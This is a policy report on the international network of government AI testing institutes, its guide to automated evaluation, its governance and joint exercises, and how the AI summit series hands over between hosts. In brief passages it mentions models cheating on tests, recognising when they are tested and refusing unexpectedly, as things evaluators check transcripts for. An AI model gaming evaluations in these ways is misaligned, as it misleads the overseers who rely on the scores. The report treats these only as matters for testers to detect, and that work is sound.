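In February 2026 the Network published a list of points its members agreed on, after workshops in San Diego the previous December. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gives eight of them. The members agreed that testers should decide what a test is for before they run it, and match the conditions to that purpose, which may be to find the model's best performance or its likely performance in ordinary use. Testers should also report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the test. The other points call for quality checks, estimates of uncertainty, a separate description of each test, headline findings that non-specialists can follow, and attention to different languages and cultures.

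These are sound principles, but two institutes could follow all eight and still get the different reading scores of the pilot. The Network's guide of July 2026 is more specific. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* advises outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and score the answers automatically. Its main recommendations are:

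- **Scoring:** Use the same criteria and graders for every model, and check automated judges against people on a representative sample.
- **Prompts and settings:** Record the temperature, the model's reasoning effort, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on.
- **Hosting:** Record which company served the model, because the same model can perform differently on different services. Compare early results with the developer's published scores.
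- **Tuning:** Improve prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another that nobody has looked at.
- **Records:** Keep complete logs, with the exact versions of the model and the test code.
- **Checking:** Read transcripts for cheating, unexpected refusals and signs that the model recognised the test.

The guide says that scoring should always be the same, but that prompts may vary if the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look weak. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it leaves institutes free to put different amounts of effort into the same model, as the American team did in the pilot. An institute could deal with this by publishing two scores, one with a fixed prompt that every country uses and one with the best prompt it could find.

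Setting tasks aside for tuning leaves fewer for the final test, which makes the final score less precise. The guide suggests, as a starting point, using a handful of tasks for exploration, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. A benchmark of 100 tasks might then leave 25 for the final test. If a model succeeds on 60% of those, the standard error would be about ten percentage points, compared with five if all 100 tasks counted. The guide calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. Institutes that want to compare final scores will need large benchmarks or will have to share the work of tuning.

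#### What the guide leaves out

The guide does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that need specialists, or tests of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. Much of the most important testing before release falls into these categories, including AISI's work on GPT-5's safeguards and on Claude Mythos's hacking ability. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network plans guidance on agents next.

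In February the members had left five questions open:

1. Should every test start from a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm?
2. What should testers put first when money and time are short?
3. How much should they share about dangerous capabilities?
4. How flexible should report templates be?
5. How should they test a complete AI system, with its tools and filters, as well as the model inside it?

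By July, individual institutes had published papers on three of them. France advised testers with limited resources to start with the decision the test will inform and to run small tests first. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about sensitive material such as test sets on weapons or effective jailbreaks. Singapore wrote about testing complete systems. These papers are members' own contributions, and the July announcement lists none on theories of harm or report templates. A shared template would be especially useful for the standard reporting format that the Paris Call promises.

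The documents are also somewhat political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) said the US institute took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The guide builds on a NIST draft. Other members may be happy with that, since the advice on logs and sample sizes is the same whoever drafts it. Who writes the draft could matter more when the Network decides what counts as harmful behaviour.

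### What companies have done

Companies have shared some methods but have published little about a common way of testing. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum funds outside safety research, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary information-sharing agreement among its members. Few details of how the agreement works are public, so outsiders can't tell whether it has made the companies' tests more alike.

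In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own evaluations on the other's models in a pilot exercise on alignment, which concerns whether a model pursues the goals it is supposed to. This can expose problems a developer has overlooked, because a rival brings different tests and has no reason to be lenient. It does less for comparability than a common set of tasks would, because if two companies use different tests and reach different conclusions, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the models or the tests.

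Felstead argued that fear of US competition law discourages closer work. Regulators might object if rivals exchanged commercially sensitive information or agreed to limit what they sell. Anthropic asked the US government in 2024 for guidance on what safety cooperation the law allows. The worry seems strongest for an agreement to delay releases. Agreeing on how to record temperature or count attempts would reveal little of commercial value and restrict no one's sales, so competition law is a weak excuse for not doing at least that.

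### Is a comparable method enough to accept another country's result?

Comparable methods are necessary but not sufficient. The most basic further requirement is that both governments test the same model. The institutes in the joint exercises could agree on one because the models they named were openly available. Before release, institutes may receive different checkpoints, so each result has to identify the version tested.

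A government can accept another country's test result and still reject its judgement that the risk is tolerable. Suppose both countries agree that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The country receiving the result may have older hospital computers than the country that ran the test, or fewer people to repair them, and so be right to worry more about the same score.

Trust in the tester also matters. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked that evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest, methods and terms of access. The letter was about evaluators working inside companies, but a government would want the same information about another country's public institute.

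Adan and colleagues added that an independent evaluator must be able to run and repeat tests over time. In the agent exercise, for example, Kenya's staff wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented role in running models in any of the three exercises. Both countries' institutes may have the skill to run tests, but an institute that only reviews others' output will have trouble checking a surprising result.

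A government could check results from abroad by repeating a small random sample of the tests, using the original tasks, settings and logs. Repeating every test would defeat the purpose of accepting foreign results. Institutes could also test a common model at regular intervals to check that their scores still agree, much as metrology institutes compare measurements before recognising one another's certificates. The pilot was a first step towards this, using one model and easy questions. The Network would need to repeat the comparison with current agents and private tasks, because public tasks may have entered the models' training data.

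Evidence that a model is dangerous is easier for another country to accept than evidence that it is safe. If an institute reports that a model broke into a test system, it can share the transcript with a trusted counterpart, whose experts can check that the attack was real. A transcript of a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because the testers may not have elicited it. Governments could therefore start acting on each other's warnings now, while still doing their own checks before accepting another country's assurance that a model is safe.

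## Who runs the international network of testing institutes?

The UK's AISI has coordinated the Network since December 2025. The US led it before then, although the post of chair was vacant for most of 2025. The ten members do the work through their national institutes, and the Network has announced no staff or budget of its own.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The Network originated in the Seoul Statement of Intent of 21 May 2024, in which leaders of ten countries and the EU expressed a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". The UK government went further and announced an agreement to work together to launch one. The leaders also listed steps their cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and creating evaluations jointly, but they didn't promise to take any of them.

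Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but did not become members of the network, while Kenya became a member without having signed. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the US think tank CSIS, traces the change to a September 2024 announcement by two US cabinet members, Gina Raimondo and Antony Blinken. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The list has not changed since the launch, and the members appear to have published no procedure for admitting others.

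The US Commerce and State departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, and the US institute became the first chair. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations. The members wanted a forum to build a common understanding of AI safety, and chose four areas of work: research, testing practice, common approaches to matters such as interpreting tests, and sharing information with a wider range of countries. According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network*, members were due to discuss governance, structure and how often to meet, but they do not seem to have published what they decided.

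When the Network launched, governments and foundations had pledged more than $11 million for research, mainly on synthetic content such as deepfakes. None of the pledges paid for running the Network. The largest pledge for a single year was $3.8 million from the US aid agency, USAID, part of which was for building up AI research in partner countries. South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years.

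### How the lead passed from the US to the UK

Elizabeth Kelly, who directed the US AI Safety Institute, was the Network's first chair. She resigned after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Goo (2025) reported in *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK's AISI, Elected as Next Chair* that the US kept its status as chair country but left the post vacant. When the institutes' directors met at the Paris summit, they raised the need for a new chair, and Oliver Ilott, then director of the UK's AISI, expressed interest. The directors elected him in Vancouver in July, for a term beginning in November.

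When the UK formally took over in early December, Adam Beaumont was AISI's interim director. By September 2026, Henry de Zoete was running the institute, its third head in about fourteen months. The UK institute kept the lead role throughout, so the role evidently belongs to the institute rather than to the person the directors elected.

The vacancy did less harm than one might expect. While the US seat was empty, Singapore and the UK led the exercise on AI agents, and Australia and Canada led work on a research agenda about the risks of AI-generated content. Members could carry on because they do nearly all the work at home with their own staff, which also gives a chair little control over them.

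When the UK took over the role, its title changed to "Network Coordinator". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the role as "helping shape" rigorous approaches to measurement. UK AISI said more specifically that in 2026 it would lead the work of turning members' discussions into detailed guidance. It did not say how long its term would last or who would come next.

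### How members meet and agree on documents

After meeting in San Francisco, members scheduled their meetings around events that many of them would attend anyway, such as ICML and NeurIPS, two large annual conferences on machine-learning research.

| Date | Place | Held beside | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | San Francisco | Nothing; a separate meeting | Mission statement; US becomes chair |
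| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Language exercise; vacant chair |
| July 2025 | Vancouver | ICML | Election of Ilott; agent exercise; first debate on the name |
| December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS | New name; UK becomes coordinator; workshops on testing |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | AI Impact Summit | Planned talks on priorities for the next phase |
| July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | First guide; problems in testing agents |

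This saves travel and puts the institutes' staff in the same city as the researchers and companies they want to talk to. But other organisations set the dates. If the pattern holds, the next meeting after Seoul will be in December, so members who wanted to discuss the break-ins of summer 2026 in person would have had to arrange an extra meeting or wait.

Attendance is also uneven. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources named nine members at the Vancouver meeting. Kenya was not among them, and the department gave no reason.

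The guide to automated testing is the best example of how members agree on a text. After the San Diego workshops and the February list of agreed points, the UK led the drafting, and members completed the guide by the Seoul meeting in July. That month, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published it on a government website as *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026).

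Members wrote separately about some of the questions they had left open. The resulting series of papers includes Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* and one from the EU AI Office. Writing separately lets an institute argue for a position without asking nine others to approve the text, but it leaves the Network without a joint view on some of the harder subjects, including how much testers should disclose about dangerous capabilities.

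The network has no public voting rule. A proposal for a new name failed in Vancouver when some members objected, and the members returned to it five months later. They may need unanimity, or the proposal may only have lacked a majority.

### What the Network does not have

The mission statement sets out aims but gives members no duties and the chair no powers. The members have not announced a secretariat, premises or a common fund. The nearest thing the Network has to a secretariat is the coordinator's own staff, who work for the British government. Early on, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, discussed a secretariat, working groups, joint funding and tiers of membership.

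Because the Network has no common budget, members avoid arguments about who pays, and no single government can shut it down by withholding its share. A member can also stop contributing without leaving. The US, for example, sat out a joint exercise but remained a member and hosted the San Diego meeting five months later, in December 2025.

The Network has no right of access to models either, so each institute makes its own arrangements with developers. AISI is a member and coordinates the Network, but the White House request still cut off its access in September 2026. The US broke no known Network rule by making the request.

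### Who designed the joint tests, and who ran them

The institutes' roles in the joint exercises give a better idea of who runs the Network than its titles do. In their November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues coded what each of the ten institutes did in each of the three exercises. This produced 29 records rather than 30 because the US took no part in the third exercise.

Three researchers separately noted, for each record, whether the institute had led all or part of the exercise, contributed new test material, or only translated, checked and analysed. They also noted whether it had run any models, then settled disagreements by discussion. Seven records are blank because the report on the pilot names only its three leaders. In the other 22, institutes led eight times, ran models without leading five times, and only contributed nine times.

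| Institute | Pilot | Language exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led | Led | Led |
| UK | Led | Led | Led |
| US | Led | Contributed | Took no part |
| Japan | Not recorded | Led | Contributed |
| Australia | Not recorded | Ran models, added material | Ran models, added material |
| France | Not recorded | Contributed a benchmark | Ran models, added material |
| South Korea | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran models, added material |
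| EU AI Office | Not recorded | Contributed | Ran models |
| Canada | Not recorded | Contributed | Contributed |
| Kenya | Not recorded | Contributed | Contributed new tasks |

Only the Singapore and UK institutes led every exercise. Each leader also ran models and built the tools for analysing the results, so the same few people chose the scoring rules and produced the scores. In the language exercise, the members discussed the harm categories, but Singapore wrote the annotation guide and the software that calculated the results.

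Other members' roles changed between exercises. Japan helped lead the language exercise, translated its data into ten languages and repeated some of the tests, then had a supporting role in the agent exercise. The EU AI Office first commented on the hacking analysis and later ran hacking tests that others had designed. The US became less involved after helping to lead the pilot in November 2024. Its only recorded part in the second exercise was commenting on the hacking analysis, and it did not take part in the third, although it sent someone to the Vancouver meeting where the Network presented the findings.

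#### What this means for smaller members

Kenya's part grew between the second and third exercises, from checking and analysing Kiswahili answers to writing new tasks about fraud. Of the four institutes that added material to the agent exercise without leading it, Kenya's was the only one with no record of running a model. Adan and colleagues distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling the computers, models and money that testing needs. Kenya gained some say over what to test but, on the public record, no control over those resources. It has no documented right to rerun its own tasks if Singapore loses interest in Kiswahili.

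Money cannot fully explain the institutes' different roles, because Canada is much richer than Kenya but had a similar role. Canada and Kenya may each have chosen to specialise in translation and analysis, but the published reports are not enough to tell. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other institutes. In the study, "none recorded" means only that a report mentions no such role, so the institute may still have had one.

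Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no record of computing power set aside for it. Some useful testing needs little computing power. In one of twelve African evaluation projects they also studied, Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, trained and tested speech-recognition models with about 20 hours on high-end processors. Testing agents on long hacking tasks takes far more computing power, so a smaller institute would probably still need help from a larger one.

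The study proposes changing the terms of that help. Each participant would get direct access to the models, for a period set out in writing, and would lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. It could also publish separately and keep using the tools it helped build. For the open-weight models used in past exercises, the Network could do most of this without asking a developer. This would be harder for unreleased models, since a developer that trusts AISI with one may not want nine more institutes to have it.

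### Why did "safety" leave the name?

In Vancouver, the US and the UK each wanted the Network's name to match the new name of its own institute. Goo reported that the US proposed replacing "Safety" with "Standards" and the UK proposed "Security", while Japan, Singapore and South Korea wanted to keep the old name. Five months later, in San Diego, the members settled on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

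Some critics see changes of this kind as a retreat. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, points to the renaming of the UK and US institutes and to the summits' move from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". It argues that each change had its own cause, but that together they lead away from checking for catastrophic risk before release. It does not discuss the Network's name, which would fit the pattern. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the Network's coordination as "increasingly nominal" because the US had withdrawn from joint testing.

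American officials have given this reading some support. NIST announced in February 2026 that the US institute would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests". The US government had also just removed "safety" from its own institute's name, so it was unlikely to want the word in the Network's name.

The case for blaming Washington alone is weaker. Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*, attributed the new name to "UK-led calls". The head of South Korea's institute, one of the three that had resisted in July, said the change was meant to realign the group's priorities with rapid changes in AI. The US dropped out of joint testing but later hosted the San Diego meeting and supplied much of the basis for the guide, so the claim that it withdrew is only half right. No other member has published a joint exercise since July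 2025 either.

On the other reading, members narrowed their work to what all ten could accept. Governments that disagree about which AI risks matter, or whether to regulate them, can still agree that testers should keep logs and report uncertainty, so a name about measurement suits them. *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2025) reported that members had resolved in Vancouver not to let their differences stop them working together.

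The network's work did become narrower. In 2024 the members issued a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and in 2025 they tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private data. Their first guide, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), deals largely with measuring capability and leaves out what the results mean. One innocent explanation is that new evaluators tend to start with automated tests, and the members may cover other kinds later.

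The two readings are compatible. The US was one of the ten members that had to accept the result, and the group may have agreed on less because of what the US was willing to support. The planned guidance on agents will be better evidence than the name of whether the narrowing is temporary. It will look temporary if the guidance covers how agents misbehave as well as what they can do.

### Can the Network do what the Paris signatories ask?

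Signatories of the Paris Call, also published as the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, recognised that the Network can help make testing methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", but gave it no instructions or money. Only four of the Network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) were on the list of signatories that Government.nl published on 10 November. The other six, including the US and the EU, have not promised to publish findings in a standard format or to help build the shared repository.

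The Network can readily develop comparable methods, since it already writes guidance on them. It took about seven months to go from workshops to a finished guide, so it could plausibly draft a reporting format in a similar time. Members would first have to decide how flexible a template should be, a question they left open in February.

Comparable results are harder to collect, because the Network cannot require an institute to submit any. A repository would also need someone to maintain it, check submissions and handle disputes over sensitive material. AISI could do this, as it already maintains Inspect, the free testing software that several institutes use. The repository would then depend on the British government's budget and on whoever succeeded the UK as coordinator.

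The Network is also poorly placed to reach "different regions". It has one African member and none from Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia. Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone signed the declaration but are not represented in the Network, even through the EU. They can read its public guides but have no say in what the next one covers. The four Network members that signed could invite these countries to work on the reporting format without waiting for the other six members, but the result would not bind the Network.

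## How do summits pass from one host to the next, and who keeps the work going?

The AI summits have no staff of their own and no published rules for choosing a host. A government volunteers, is confirmed at the current summit, and then puts together its own team and agenda. By 2028, six governments will have hosted or co-hosted a summit. The 2023 Bletchley summit had a dedicated session on testing, but testing does not appear in the official theme or priorities for the Geneva summit in June 2027.

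### From Bletchley to Geneva

| Summit | How the host emerged | Partner | Who prepared it | Testing on the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 1–2 November 2023 | The UK proposed the summit | None | The prime minister's AI adviser and officials | A session and a chair's statement |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea agreed at Bletchley | UK, as co-host | British and South Korean negotiators | The Seoul commitments; plans for a network of institutes |
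| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France came forward at Bletchley | India, as co-chair | President Macron's special envoy, Anne Bouverot | One subject among many; the Network presents its language exercise |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | India took over after co-chairing Paris | None named | India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | The Network plans talks beside the summit |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland volunteered in June 2025 | United Arab Emirates | Two Swiss government departments; Fabiola Gianotti as delegate | "Safe use" is part of one priority |
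| United Arab Emirates, 2028 | The announcement came in New Delhi | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |

The handover from Bletchley to Seoul was the smoothest, because the UK helped to run both summits. The same 28 countries and the EU took part, and the organisers again held a day for ministers and a smaller meeting of leaders. Some of the same people worked on both, including Henry de Zoete, who now directs AISI. He led the British preparations for Bletchley and then was the UK's co-lead negotiator for Seoul. This continuity probably helped turn Bletchley's general statement on testing into the companies' specific promises in Seoul.

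The Paris summit was much bigger, with the French organisers expecting more than 90 countries and adding subjects such as the future of work and culture. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a leaked draft statement that barely mentioned the aims of Bletchley. It also cites a Times report that the US had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had not come to talk about AI safety. The companies' safety frameworks were also due in Paris, but the summit series had no staff to check who had published one.

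The New Delhi summit was similarly broad. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* predicted that it would probably fail to reach any meaningful agreement on international governance because it was "too crowded a platform, with too many agendas". The summit did produce a New Delhi Declaration, but the US and China each promoted their own programmes. According to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, the American initiatives included a Tech Corps, which would offer other countries technical help with AI, and a scheme to connect those countries' companies with American AI products. China's delegation spoke about cooperation on governance and the benefits of open-source models.

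#### How Switzerland got the 2027 summit

Switzerland offered to host the 2027 summit eight months before India held its own. The Swiss Federal Council asked its communications and foreign affairs departments to begin preparing with India, according to its *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). By January 2026 the preparations were complete and funding was secured, according to *AI Summit 2027* (2026), a press release from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The final decision was left to the New Delhi summit, where the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced that his country was ready to host. The published accounts mention no rival candidate and no vote, so the decision was probably a formality.

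In August the government appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate for the summit. She will help set its direction, bring in senior figures and encourage initiatives that could result. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that the federal government plans to spend nearly six million francs on organising the event. Outside contributors will add to that. The announcements mention no money for following up on the results after June 2027.

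The Swiss agenda has already shifted. In February, Parmelin said Geneva would concentrate on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance. In July another Swiss minister, Albert Rösti, stressed the participation of developing countries and closer links between rule-making, science and practical use (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). By August the theme had become "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the summit's two priorities are AI as a source of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

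Testing would fit under that second priority. BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says the framework is deliberately open to new developments, and that a series of preliminary events, Road to Geneva, will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Network could hold an event on testing in that series without first persuading the Swiss to add the subject to the main programme.

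The arrangement with the United Arab Emirates is less clear. Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit* (2026) says the country will co-chair the Geneva summit and host the next one the following year. According to Swissinfo, Parmelin spoke only of working with the Emirates. A co-chair would normally expect a say over the final text, while a partner might only observe and prepare for its own summit.

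Every host after the UK was among the governments at Bletchley, and none of the many participants that have joined since has hosted yet. The gaps between summits have also grown, from about six months between Bletchley and Seoul to roughly nine and then twelve months for the next two. Sixteen months will separate New Delhi from Geneva. Anthropic alone made five notable releases in less than five months of 2026, so a promise made at one summit may concern models that are several generations old by the next.

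### The Oxford memo and what became of it

A few weeks before the Paris summit, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposed a more settled arrangement for the summits. The paper came from a group convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and drew on a workshop with people who had organised the earlier summits. Its thirty authors included de Zoete, researchers from Chinese institutions and two Google DeepMind employees, though not every author endorsed every recommendation.

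Their main advice was to keep the summit series focused on the most capable AI systems, because no other forum specialised in them. They then compared ways of organising five parts of the work.

| Element | Options compared | Recommendation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; competing bids; turns by region; joint hosts | Regions take turns and countries within them bid, two years ahead | Hosts named to 2028, with no published bidding process |
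| Secretariat | The host's own team; a small core team that stays between summits; an independent body | The small core team | Each host still uses its own team |
| Participation | Host's choice; fixed criteria; core group with guests; every country | A core track on advanced AI and a wider track on public benefits | Not adopted |
| Agenda | The host; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts together; a steering committee | Three hosts plan together, with a multi-year roadmap | The host still decides, though Switzerland has worked with India and the Emirates |
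| Frequency | Yearly with working groups; roughly every six months; yearly with a technical meeting in between | Yearly, with the technical meeting | Sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva |

A sixth recommendation was regular contact with the UN and the Network. Rösti announced the Geneva dates at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and the Network has met alongside the summits, but such contact still depends on what each host wants.

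#### Two tracks

The two-track proposal matters most for testing. A core group of governments would discuss advanced AI, with the leading companies as members or observers. The host would choose the topics for a second track and invite many more countries. Velasco and colleagues suggested criteria for the core group, such as a country's AI capabilities and whether it had legal authority over leading developers. On that basis they named 15 countries and the EU as possible members, including China, which is not in the Network.

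The arrangement would keep other subjects from squeezing out testing, but it would also exclude most countries from the summit's most important session. The paper acknowledged the risk that people would see the series as a rich countries' club and expressed the hope that the wider track would make up for it. That seems optimistic, because a country such as Sierra Leone, which signed the Paris Call, might reasonably want to discuss the dangers of frontier models as well as their benefits.

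The hosting proposal would also have excluded Switzerland, which volunteered to host in 2027, if governments had adopted the suggested list as written. Only members of the core group could bid, and Switzerland was not on the list. Yet the proposal called for neutral venues so that the major AI powers would attend, and few countries are more neutral than Switzerland.

Bidding can also end in deadlock. This happened with the UN climate conferences, which Velasco and colleagues gave as the example of bidding, when Australia and Türkiye both wanted to host in 2026. The two countries settled the matter only in November 2025, when they agreed that Türkiye would hold the conference and Australia would lead the negotiations. The AI summits have so far avoided such contests, perhaps because few governments have wanted to host.

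#### The 2026 update

The memo called for governments to name the next three hosts and begin setting up the secretariat within six months, and to agree within a year on who could participate and how hosts should hand over to one another. In July 2026, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) updated the memo under the same title. They found that the series had grown and had hosts through 2028, but still relied on informal governance, agendas driven by each host and an ad hoc secretariat. They again argued for two tracks, along with coordinated agendas, technical meetings and a more durable secretariat.

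*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, had been more positive the year before, describing a shift from ad hoc gatherings to a more structured, recurring process. The calendar supports this, since governments now know who will host two summits ahead. But the only recommendation they have largely followed is the one that requires existing hosts to give up nothing. A shared agenda or a standing team would require each host to give up some control over an event it pays for and its leader wants to shape.

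### Three ways to keep continuity

#### A troika

The G20, a forum of major economies, uses a troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts work together. The incoming host learns how the last meeting worked, and nobody has to create an institution or agree on a shared budget. The arrangement mostly takes up officials' time.

The same informality also creates weaknesses. Velasco and colleagues warned of patchy records and lost knowledge, since each government keeps its own files and moves its staff to other jobs. A troika also needs its three members to be on reasonable terms. In November 2025, President Trump said that South Africa, which had just hosted the G20, would not be invited to the American summit in 2026, which would make it hard for the outgoing host to help its successor.

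India, Switzerland and the Emirates already amount to a loose troika for the AI summits. India worked with Switzerland on the preparations, and the Emirates will have a part in the Geneva summit. The three could make this arrangement more useful by publishing a shared agenda. In the EU, three countries that will hold the Council presidency in succession agree on an 18-month programme, and each still sets priorities for its own turn. Velasco and colleagues noted that the largest of the three might dominate, and that a shared programme leaves each host less able to react to events. For example, an agenda written in early 2026 would not have covered that summer's break-ins unless the hosts had revised it.

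#### A secretariat lent by another organisation

A forum can also borrow staff from an existing body. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, hosts the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which France and Canada began in 2018. GPAI gets experienced staff and a place to keep its records without building its own administration, but members still have to negotiate the terms and find the money.

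The main drawback is that the forum also takes on the other organisation's political problems. China is not a member of the OECD and might distrust records kept by OECD staff. AISI, the Network's coordinator, would face the same problem. It has the technical knowledge to track promises about testing, but not everyone at a summit would see it as neutral. Velasco and colleagues warned that China and other countries outside the Network might feel excluded and lose interest if the summits relied heavily on it.

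The ITU would be more neutral because it is a UN agency with nearly universal membership. It already runs an annual AI summit in Geneva. But its work covers much more than frontier models. Its 2026 summit had a workshop on testing alongside sessions on deepfakes, quantum computing and energy. Borrowing its staff might preserve the records of the AI summits but make it harder to keep a narrow focus.

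#### A permanent secretariat

The UN climate conferences change host each year but have a permanent secretariat, created under the 1992 climate convention. Its staff organise the meetings, keep the texts and collect the reports that countries must submit. A new host brings its own priorities but does not have to work out what countries agreed under earlier hosts.

A secretariat is the most reliable arrangement and by far the most expensive. Governments approved a core budget of €81.5 million for 2026 and 2027 for the climate secretariat, which serves a treaty with nearly 200 parties. An AI secretariat could be much smaller, but its members would still have to agree on who pays, where it sits and who appoints its head. The country or organisation that houses it can also gain extra influence. Secretariat staff can record that a country has missed a target, but they have little power to do anything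 about it.

Most organisations with a secretariat started with a treaty or other formal agreement and held summits afterwards. Velasco and colleagues pointed out that the AI summits would reverse this order if they gained a secretariat. Starting without a formal agreement let the series begin quickly, but governments would now have to negotiate rules for summits they are used to running without any.

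#### What a small team would cost

Velasco and colleagues preferred a core team, an option between a troika and a permanent secretariat. The team would stay in place from one summit to the next, while each host added its own people and kept control of the event. They compared it to the OECD's support for the G20, a role that has caused controversy.

Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. A team of five, at an assumed cost of 200,000 francs per person per year, would cost one million francs a year, about a sixth of what the Swiss government plans to spend on organising a two-day summit. The team could keep a public list of every promise, ask companies and governments for evidence, and brief the next host, but it could not test a model or settle an argument about whether a company had broken a promise.

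Deciding who employs the team would be harder. If the host does, the team changes with the host, but some governments will object to an outside organisation doing it. Two or three hosts could share the cost and each lend staff for several years, which would at least keep the whole team from leaving at once.

### The G7 and G20 also rotate

The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, rotates hosts in a fixed order, so its members know years ahead who will be in charge. Its small administration changes each year, and members can't know in advance what the next leader will care about.

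#### Evian, June 2026

France hosted the G7 at Evian from 15 to 17 June 2026 and invited the heads of AI companies, which was unprecedented. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce among the guests. The G7 leaders discussed regulation and infrastructure with them over a working lunch. The leaders also adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, and talked about sharing information on AI incidents.

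The leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started under Japan's presidency in 2023. The process includes a framework in which AI developers report how they manage risks. Officials had updated that framework only a month before Evian, around a meeting of digital ministers, so the technical work continued even though the leaders may have lost interest in it. The OECD runs the reporting system, which helps explain why it did not depend on any one presidency. But companies have less reason to take part if heads of government no longer ask about the results.

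The US takes over the G7 presidency in 2027. It may keep some of the French agenda, but it is unlikely to sponsor common international tests because it prefers voluntary testing under American control. The UK, France and others will have to pursue those tests elsewhere, and the British government has chosen the G20.

#### The Manchester Compact

In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the UK would use its G20 presidency to negotiate a global agreement on AI. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he presented Britain as an honest broker. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

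Burnham gave more detail to a committee of MPs on 30 November 2026, the day after he received a letter from AISI. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development, but it could not say how far the process would go. Burnham told the committee that this should be the start of a new conversation about AI.

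UK Prime Minister Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) states its central principle, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and the use of AI for good. It would also call for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). No draft is public yet, so we can't tell whether those checks would come before release or whether a government could do them itself.

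The G20 has a clear advantage over the Paris Call because both the US and China are members. Its summit also has a fixed date. The UK will chair the G20 in 2027 while AISI, if it remains coordinator, leads the Network. British officials could turn the Network's agreed points on testing into language for leaders to sign. No AI summit host since Seoul has been able to draw on a government tester with AISI's experience.

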